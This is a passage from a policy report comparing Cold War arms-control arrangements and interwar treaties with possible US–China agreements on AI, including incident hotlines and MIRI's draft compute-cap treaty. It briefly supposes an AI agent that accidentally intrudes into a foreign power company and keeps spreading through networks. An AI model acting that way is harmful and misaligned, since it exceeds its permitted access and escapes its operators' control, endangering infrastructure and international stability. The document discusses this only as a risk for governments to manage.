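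Routine use by specialists mattered more. By the 1980s the naval reviews were the only direct contact between the two militaries, and Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that they changed the navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. The officers understood the problem and met out of public view. The Soviet navy also enjoyed being the only Soviet service to deal with its American counterpart as an equal, which gave it a reason to protect the arrangement. American and Chinese officers have also held regular meetings, but China keeps cancelling them.

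The main difference was that both superpowers wanted fewer incidents. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the strongest motive. By 1970 the Soviet navy was operating all over the world, and a Soviet interpreter privately said its leaders worried about young captains far from home. Each side also spied on the other from ships that the other could harass. The Soviet Union declined to negotiate in 1968 but accepted once these concerns had grown. China had much less to lose from incidents near its own coast. In 2012, Redden and Saunders thought this might change within 10 to 15 years as China's navy expanded, but confrontations were still frequent a decade later.

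Milley's success in 2020 fits this explanation. China answered when it feared an attack and wanted reassurance. It refused in 2023, when it was angry and embarrassed and a conversation would mainly have helped the Americans. A shared interest therefore seems necessary, while specialists and regular meetings help turn it into habits that can survive a bad year in relations.

### What an AI channel would need

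Both governments would probably want to talk after some AI incidents. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the intrusion was an attack, and Washington would want to say that it was not. If the agent had only stolen files, China might prefer to protest in public and leave the call unanswered, as it did over the balloon. Chinese officials could also revive the seatbelt objection, since a channel for explaining accidents might make American companies more willing to test dangerous agents on the open internet.

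The two governments would need an emergency line and a duty to report accidents. Each government can decide for itself when to use the line, as with the 1963 US–Soviet hotline. But a duty to report needs agreed triggers and deadlines, because a government that discovers its own embarrassing accident may prefer to stay silent. Chinese commentators have already asked for such triggers and deadlines.

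For the emergency line, they should at least settle these points beforehand:

- **Who answers.** Each side should name an office that is staffed day and night, and a deputy, to avoid another argument like the one in 2021.
- **How to acknowledge a message.** Freeman and McFarland pass on a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line on which an official can confirm receipt without replying. This would suit China's system, because a junior official could do it without committing the leadership to anything.
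- **How fast.** The 48 hours allowed on the military line would be far too long if an agent were still spreading through computer networks.
- **What to say.** The navies had signals for what a ship was about to do. An AI equivalent might be a standard message stating that an agent is out of control, which systems it has reached and how to block it.

Companies are harder to include than navies were. Pedrozo objected to a naval agreement with China partly because it would not have covered the fishing boats and civilian agencies that did most of the harassing. Private companies run most frontier models, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists their absence among the weaknesses of the proposed alert system. Company engineers should probably attend a yearly technical review. Victims of a breach may publish what happened, so complete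 secrecy would be difficult, but the governments could still keep their own explanations private.

The review would also need some protection from politics. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. That habit will be hard to form if the trade negotiators who run the AI Dialogue cancel meetings whenever they quarrel over tariffs. A separate technical team, with a written promise to keep meeting when other talks stop, would be safer.

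None of this requires a treaty in the American sense. The hotline and naval agreements both took effect on signature, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress may still need to pass a law requiring companies to report incidents to the government. A binding executive agreement would still be worth having, because it would be little harder to conclude than a memorandum and would give officials an argument like the one that saved the 1980 review.

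Even a binding agreement would not make China answer a hotline in a crisis. The US could get some indication beforehand of how China would respond by reporting a minor incident of its own and seeing how long Beijing takes to acknowledge it.

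## Keeping to arms limits without a treaty in force: SALT II and New START

For more than six years, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limits in SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that never took effect. Since February 2026, Russia has said the same about New START, a later treaty that has expired. In both cases the limits stayed the same while their legal force changed, so these are the closest tests of whether a promise can replace a binding agreement.

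### Limits that satellites could check

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the product of the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on its two best-known numerical limits at Vladivostok in 1974, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and negotiators then spent more than four years working out the rest.

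SALT II, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, instead of inspectors. Neither country could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites cannot see warheads, so the treaty mostly limited missile launchers and bombers, which they can photograph. If a country had developed and tested a type of launcher for multi-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as holding one, so the other country did not need to check inside each launcher.

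In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. He later announced that the US would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Ronald Reagan, who thought the treaty badly flawed, said in 1982 that he would not "undercut" it if the Soviets showed equal restraint. These promises had some legal support at first, because a country that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. By the end of 1985, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret White House directive, called the Soviet promise a political commitment.

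| Limit in the treaty | What happened under the promises |
|---|---|
| 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | The Soviet Union had 2,504 in 1979 and slightly more in 1985, by American counts |
| 1,320 launchers for multi-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles | The US stayed within it until November 1986 |
| 1,200 launchers for multi-warhead missiles, of which 820 could be on land | The Soviet Union built up to within a few launchers of both |
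| One new type of long-range land-based missile | The US accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second |

The promises to observe SALT II left out the treaty's one large cut. If the treaty had taken effect on time, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. The White House instead interpreted the Soviet promise as a commitment not to exceed the existing total of 2,504. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* complained that the US was obeying the treaty "as if it were law" while the Soviets remained at least 250 above its ceiling.

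### Disputes over Soviet compliance

American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had exceeded even the higher cap. Gertz (1986) reported a count of between 2,522 and 2,544, at most 1.6 percent over. The dispute was partly about what to count, since the Soviets said they had turned some old Bison bombers into refuelling tankers. American officials also disagreed among themselves. The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985) quoted one who called the administration's public report on violations a "political document" and said it gave an unbalanced picture.

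The dispute over the SS-25 missile was more serious. The Soviets said it was a permitted update of the older SS-13. American analysts had watched more than 20 test flights and thought it was a completely different missile. Gertz reported that it could carry about 50 percent more weight, when the treaty allowed an update to add only 5 percent. The Soviets also encrypted almost all the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, this made it harder for the US to verify key provisions. The US could count Soviet launchers quite well by satellite, but satellites were much less help in deciding whether a missile was new.

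The two governments could still argue their disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission. They had set up this joint body under a separate memorandum in 1972, so it kept meeting even though SALT II was not in force.

A binding treaty did not prevent similar disputes. In the same years the US accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was in force, by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets denied that violation too and kept building. They admitted it only in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to improve relations, and then agreed to tear the radar down.

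### When the old submarines ran out

To stay under the SALT II ceilings, the US had to scrap older weapons as new ones arrived. In 1985 Reagan dismantled a Poseidon missile submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, and described this as going "the extra mile". That December he agreed to keep observing the treaty past its expiry date of 31 December 1985. The issue arose again in May 1986, when a new submarine, the USS Nevada, was about to begin sea trials. Reagan retired two more Poseidon submarines, but he said in his statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that the US had long planned to do so when their reactor cores ran out. He had considered refuelling them and decided it wasn't worth the money.

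That April, Gregg and Watson explained more frankly how the policy worked in a memo to Vice President George H. W. Bush, *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*. They wrote that the US could continue not to undercut the treaty because it had two submarines available to destroy, and that this was "not the same as abiding" by it. By November the US would have no old systems left to retire to offset its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, and the military would have to "cut up perfectly good systems" to stay within the limit.

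On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the US would no longer base its forces on SALT II. The US exceeded the treaty's limits on 28 November, when its 131st bomber equipped to carry cruise missiles entered service. The six months' warning matched the notice the treaty would have required for withdrawal, but the bomber programme's schedule determined the date.

Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason for abandoning the SALT II limits. The violations probably contributed to his decision, since his administration had complained about them for years, but he had kept to the limits during those years. He stopped when the limits were about to require the US to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

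Existing plans therefore explain most of the American restraint, although the promise affected its timing. The US had to get rid of an old submarine when a new one arrived, rather than keep both for a few more years. The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. The Soviet Union dismantled some SS-11 launchers as it deployed the SS-25, and its multi-warhead forces came close to the limits of 820 and 1,200 without passing them. This suggests Soviet planners took the limits seriously, or had helped choose limits that suited their plans.

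The limits also left both countries plenty of room to expand. In 1979 the US had 550 land-based launchers for multi-warhead missiles and no plans for more, but the treaty allowed 820. From 1979 to 1986, Soviet missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000, and the treaty allowed most of this increase because it limited launchers.

Reagan replaced the old promise with a looser one, that the US would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did. But he said that "no policy of interim restraint is a substitute for an agreement" on deep reductions, and the two countries signed one, START, in 1991.

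### New START and its inspectors

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Both countries had met the limits by February 2018, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*.

New START limited warheads as well as launchers, and satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors from each country visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. The two governments also notified each other whenever they moved a weapon covered by the treaty, and exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

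Verification broke down well before New START expired. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, saying Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the US. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He wanted the US to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks before he would resume it. But Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

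A Russian diplomat announced the following month that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that the halt included warnings of missile tests, but Russia had said in February that it would keep giving them under a separate 1988 agreement.

For the next three years, the US had to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise without Russian data. In January 2025, the State Department said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia therefore seems to have roughly kept its promise, although fighting in Ukraine gave it other uses for its money. Even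 if Russia was within the limit all year, it had no good way to prove it after stopping the inspections and data exchanges.

### Putin's offer and the American response

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The US would have to do the same and avoid "steps that would undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence", as quoted by the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts. The offer did not include inspections or data sharing. Putin could also have withdrawn easily by deciding that an American missile defence system upset the balance.

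Donald Trump at first called the offer a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that the two sides discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi just before the deadline. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump called it badly negotiated, said Russia was "grossly" violating it and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

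Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, also objected that New START left out Russia's large stock of tactical weapons. The voluntary cuts of 1991 had reduced that stock, but without any count of the weapons. He added that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when China was expanding its arsenal, according to RFE/RL. China answered that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

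Two former American officials gave the Senate opposite advice that week. Charles Richard, who had commanded US nuclear forces, opposed a one-year extension unless Russia restored verification, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the New START negotiations, warned that if the US rejected the offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

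Gottemoeller has the better argument for an arrangement lasting only a year. The US had already relied on an unverified Russian promise for three years, and it could have dropped the new one as soon as intelligence pointed to a large violation. Richard's objection would become stronger the longer the arrangement lasted, because small uncertainties about Russian warheads would accumulate and Russia would have little reason to let inspectors back.

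### Since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the US did. He said he had reason to think that the US was in no hurry to exceed them. The US has made no matching promise.

The US has instead prepared to deploy more weapons. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had started putting extra missiles on some submarines by 10 February. It is unclear whether the extra missiles took the US above 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Air Force said that, if ordered, it could add warheads to its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each, and make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. On 3 March, the Air Force tested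 a Minuteman with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle. A Russian planner would have to allow for the possibility that the US has passed 1,550 warheads, though none of this proves that it has.

Talks have made no progress. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to them but had received no reply to its proposals, Vedomosti reported. In a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the 1985 Geneva sentence on nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti that the meeting might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect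 formal arms control talks.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it has exceeded the old limits. That is weaker evidence of compliance than it would have been in 2020, when each had to send the other its numbers.

### What the promises kept and what they lost

The SALT II promises were specific enough that officials knew exactly what their leaders wanted. Pentagon planners knew that the 131st bomber would break a limit, and which submarines they could scrap to delay that. The promises also survived changes of leadership on both sides. Reagan kept Carter's policy for more than five years despite disliking the treaty, and the Soviet promise lasted through three changes of leader.

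Neither set of promises gave much assurance that a country would keep to the limits once doing so put it at a disadvantage. But ratifying SALT II would not by itself have kept its limits in place any longer, because the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, eleven months before the US stopped observing it.

The largest loss was the regular exchange of data. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are on a missile. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, who said inspections had also helped American intelligence understand how Russia organised its forces. A notification that a missile was leaving its base for maintenance saved analysts from guessing why it had moved. NTI warns that without such information, and without the treaty's commission to discuss it, each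 side may plan for the worst case. New START also protected the satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that if one stops working now, analysts may suspect the start of an attack.

Governments could in principle exchange data under a political commitment, but Putin offered only to keep to New START's numerical limits. He could make that offer in one sentence because negotiators had already agreed what counted as a deployed warhead, just as Carter and Brezhnev could refer to the definitions in SALT II. Trump and Xi have no such text on AI, so if they promised to limit frontier models, their officials would still have to negotiate what the promise covered.

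## Two binding treaties that failed: battleships and biological weapons

A week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised Americans to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a binding agreement holds back the countries that honour it, to the benefit of those that do not, and gives two examples. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 after its rivals had spent years fitting their navies to the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building biological weapons.

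The R Street Institute blames both failures on the difficulty of verifying other countries' compliance and on how little countries risked by cheating. It expects AI to be at least as difficult, because nobody can measure a model's power as navies measured a ship's tonnage. It proposes crisis channels, voluntary norms and regular talks that leave American companies free to advance, rather than a non-binding limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another think tank, similarly argues that governments cannot count and cap AI like a class of weapons, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind.

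### Limits on battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. They could hardly afford it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japan's naval spending rose more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of the national budget. Britain's economy shrank by nearly 10 percent in 1921. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap.

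The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set a 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) lists the tonnage each navy gave up.

| | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships given up (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
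| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The treaty defined scrapping as sinking a ship, breaking it up or turning it into a target, and navies usually had to do this within 18 months.

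The parties had to tell each other the size and building dates of every replacement ship. They had no right to inspect anything, but they hardly needed one, because battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide", in the words of a 19FortyFive commentary. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, count 66 capital ships that the three main powers scrapped or cancelled.

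The rivalry then moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. By the middle of 1923 Japan had 29 cruisers in service or under construction. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) says that the Japanese navy treated its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships and designed the best in the world. Talks on limiting smaller ships failed in Geneva in 1927, and the three powers did not agree on limits until 1930, in London. A cap on the size of AI training runs could likewise push companies towards methods the cap did not cover.

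### Why Japan signed and why it left

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength, which it thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it difficult for their fleets to fight near Japan.

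Katō also thought Japan would lose a building race. President Warren Harding privately told a journalist what would happen if the others refused to agree: "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Katō reasoned that even an inferior ratio would limit American shipbuilding. Some of his officers were furious. Costlow describes another admiral, Katō Kanji, shouting in tears that his war with America had started that day.

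By the 1930s, such officers had more influence. The Depression had turned Americans' attention to problems at home, and Maurer and Maurer argue that Japanese naval leaders stopped fearing American shipbuilding capacity because they doubted Congress would pay to use it. Politicians who wanted restraint were also in danger. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the treaty as prime minister, later opposed large increases in military spending as finance minister, and rebel soldiers murdered him in 1936.

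Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador cited Article 23 and rejected the ratio system. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement or to disturb international peace."

Under Article 23, if one country gave notice, the treaty ended for all of them two years later, so the United States and Britain were free of it on the same day as Japan, 31 December 1936. This seriously weakens the R Street Institute's account, in which a country leaves and builds freely while its former partners remain constrained. Those partners signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size of ships, but it had escape clauses. When Japan refused to join, they raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 to 16 inches, and in 1938 they raised the limit on battleships themselves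 to 45,000 tons.

Japan laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1937. Japan had kept to the binding notice period but then ignored its ambassador's non-binding assurance. The notice period may have caused little delay, since such ships took years to design. Japan did not respect every treaty, however. According to an American telegram from December 1934, published by the Office of the Historian, Japan had a "legal right" to leave the naval treaty but had broken the Nine-Power Treaty, another product of the Washington conference. In that treaty, eight countries had promised not to seek new privileges in China, and Japan had since invaded Manchuria.

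### What the treaty saved and what it may have cost

The naval treaty worked for more than a decade before it ended. Takahashi told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and have "a little surplus for the future". American naval spending fell from $816 million in 1921 to $312 million in 1926, though part of that fall was normal after a war. The naval historian John Jordan thinks the treaty achieved its limited aims and suited all five countries fairly well, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025).

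Costlow makes a better case for the R Street Institute's view than the institute's own paper does. He argues that the treaty created habits that outlasted its usefulness. British admirals found it hard to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians hoped for further cuts. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. As a result, the United States and Britain rearmed slowly. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack first.

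*Naval Treaty*, on Papers Past, reports that *The Times* of London said everyone had foreseen Japan's withdrawal. The notice period gave the other signatories two more years, but the United States made poor use of them. Krepon writes that in 1936 it did not plan to reach the strength the treaties allowed until 1942.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, later blamed Congress, the president and the public for this, not the treaty. He was defending his own work, but he was mostly right. The treaties let the US build many more cruisers and destroyers than Congress would fund. Costlow himself says arms agreements usually confirm what governments have already decided. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume there would be no great war for ten years. If politics explains most of the cuts, it probably explains most of the later weakness too.

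Some of the American restraint was voluntary. Japan walked out of the next London talks in 1936, and Maurer and Maurer say that Franklin Roosevelt still held back naval building in the hope of tempting it back. This did not work, and he later ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match. Avoiding treaties would not have prevented this mistake.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but lets them keep these for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Whitehair and Brugger note in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that it contains no verification measures. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

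The United States had already decided to give up its offensive biological weapons programme, partly because officials thought the weapons had little military use. Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972 with journalists watching. The convention later made it harder for the US to reverse that decision, but did not cause it. The R Street Institute is therefore wrong to count American restraint as a concession made for the treaty.

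It also says that the Soviet Union began its secret programme immediately after signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the programme to the 1920s and says that Soviet leaders decided to expand it sometime between 1969 and 1971. They therefore already intended to break the ban when they signed it.

The Soviet government greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation with some forty sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons, for example by making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated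 of its kind.

The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who were not present when leaders made the decision. In his account, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling behind and knew that the government would pay more readily for weapons than for medicines. He won over Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. Both could argue that the Americans were surely developing such weapons too.

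### How Moscow heard Nixon's announcement

Nixon made his 1969 announcement outside any treaty and then destroyed the weapons, which made it an unusually convincing signal by the standards of most leaders. But Soviet officials seem to have distrusted it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that American weapons work was continuing. Officials who favoured a new programme could say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

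Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew better but did not tell everyone below them. The United States may also have undermined its own signal. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg write in a history that American intelligence had spread false stories of a continuing secret programme, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They think these stories may have led the Soviet Union to make much more anthrax.

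The United States could show that it had emptied particular buildings, but not that nobody was making biological weapons elsewhere. The Soviet officials who wanted such weapons had strong reasons to doubt Nixon. Gorbachev could not count the American warheads that Bush promised in 1991 to destroy either, but he wanted to make similar cuts himself.

### Discovery and the failed protocol

An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The first insider defected in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. He was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Also in 1992, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had violated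 the convention and ordered it to stop. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since called the programme purely defensive, and outsiders still cannot visit the military institutes.

The R Street Institute is right that other countries did not foresee this, but it is less clear that the Soviet Union gained much advantage. The scientists whom Zilinskas interviewed could only guess how the generals meant to use the weapons, and one guess was that they would infect Americans who had survived a nuclear war. The weapons could have killed huge numbers of people, but it is hard to show that they gave Moscow any power over the United States that its nuclear missiles did not.

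From 1995 the convention's members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. About fifty countries wanted to finish the talks, according to the Acronym Institute. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would do little to help verify compliance but would put national security and business secrets at risk (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). He told reporters the same day that even without a protocol, the ban remained a "solemn obligation" for all 143 members (USINFO 2001). That December, the United States asked a review conference to end the negotiating group's mandate, about an hour before the conference was due to close (Frontline, *Verification woes*).

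The American objections were reasonable up to a point. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, so inspectors might learn a company's secrets without settling whether it had broken the rules. Governments also disagreed about export controls and research on defences against biological attack, and the talks might well have failed anyway. But even a protocol that caught only some violations would have made cheating riskier. The United States rejected the protocol and asked to end the talks, which helped preserve the weakness that the R Street Institute now gives as a reason not to sign treaties.

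### Three possible causes of failure

The two treaties were both binding, but they failed for different reasons.

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Japan followed the rules for leaving | The Soviet Union ignored the ban |
| Verification | Other countries could see battleships being built | None |
| Interests | The treaty suited Japan's leaders in 1922 but not in 1934 | Soviet leaders wanted the weapons from the start |

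Japan's leaders no longer wanted to stay in the naval treaty, so better inspections would not have kept Japan in. Shorter terms or regular renegotiation might have helped a little, but the governments tried both and still could not satisfy the Japanese navy.

The Soviet case is more clearly a failure of verification. If other countries had had the right to visit suspicious laboratories, they would have been more likely, though not certain, to have discovered before 1989 a factory built to produce anthrax. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a convention with inspections, but its refusal would at least have given other countries some warning of its intentions.

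Making the treaties binding did not prevent either failure, but there is little evidence that it caused them. Such evidence would have to include honest countries that gave up something important because a treaty required it and then suffered for it. Britain and the United States in the 1930s come closest, but their own budgets and politics explain much of what happened to their navies.

### Whether a promise would have done better

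All three main naval powers wanted to save money in 1921, so they might have cancelled some ships after a joint statement. The treaty's other terms would have been harder to achieve that way. Japan accepted its lower ratio only in exchange for the limits on fortifications, and Katō had to impose the bargain on his own officers. His successors could have dropped a political commitment as soon as they gained power. Japan might then have started its new battleships up to two years earlier, if its designs were ready.

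Congress neglected the navy even when the treaties allowed it to build ships, so it is hard to believe that it would have spent more under a non-binding promise, though such a promise might have left the Americans less complacent.

A non-binding ban on biological weapons would probably have done slightly worse than the convention. The Soviet Union would have had the same reasons to cheat and the same chance of hiding it, but the convention's two small benefits would have been less likely. Zilinskas says that Soviet officials kept the programme even more secret than their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Perhaps the secrecy slowed the scientists down, though it also made the programme harder to find. The convention also gave Yeltsin a clear rule that he could admit had been broken.

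The danger of secret cheating therefore applies to any limit that a country obeys without being able to check its rival. If Trump and Xi announced a cap on frontier models and the United States complied, it would be as exposed as under an unverified treaty. It could abandon the cap more quickly than a treaty, but only after discovering that China had cheated. The R Street Institute's argument supports insisting on verification, or avoiding limits altogether if verification proves impossible, but it is a poor reason to prefer a promise to a treaty.

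Exit is easier to handle. Negotiators could copy Article 23, so that an AI agreement would end for both countries if either left. They would want much less than two years' notice, since a lead in AI can disappear in months.

A change of interests would be harder to guard against. Japan signed when it expected to lose a race and left when it thought it might win one. Chris McGuire believes China is close enough to think it can catch up, which suggests that Beijing now has more in common with the Japan of 1934. Maurer and Maurer draw a similar comparison with China's nuclear forces and conclude that the United States should build up its own, because rivals negotiate when they fear American power. Harding's threat worked because the United States risked little except money in a battleship race. An AI race could end in disaster for both countries, so an American president would take a much greater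 risk by threatening one.

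## What a binding AI agreement would have to contain

Governments have published no definitions for AI comparable to those in SALT II, so the detailed treaty drafts come from private researchers. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much more detailed draft.

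Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think companies are not on track to make such systems safe, and that a failure could cause human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign, but their draft agreement is still a good test case because a milder limit on frontier models would need most of the same parts.

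### MIRI's draft, part by part

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that ran the agreement, and other countries would join over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would catch up, probably in a couple of years. So even a perfect bilateral agreement would only delay this unless other countries joined.

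The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that gives a model its abilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies could keep using models of that size but could not train new ones.

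To enforce this, the council would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A cheat would therefore gain little from one hidden cluster, but could gain much more from a few hundred working together.

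Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. Without limits on research, the council would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes. The research limits would probably meet more resistance in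 the United States than any other provision, because a law against publishing mathematics would be challenged in court.

Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means" to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against weapons programmes, which suggests sabotage or force. A small country might take that threat seriously, but the US and China are both nuclear powers. If one of them cheated, the other would more likely impose sanctions and resume its own training.

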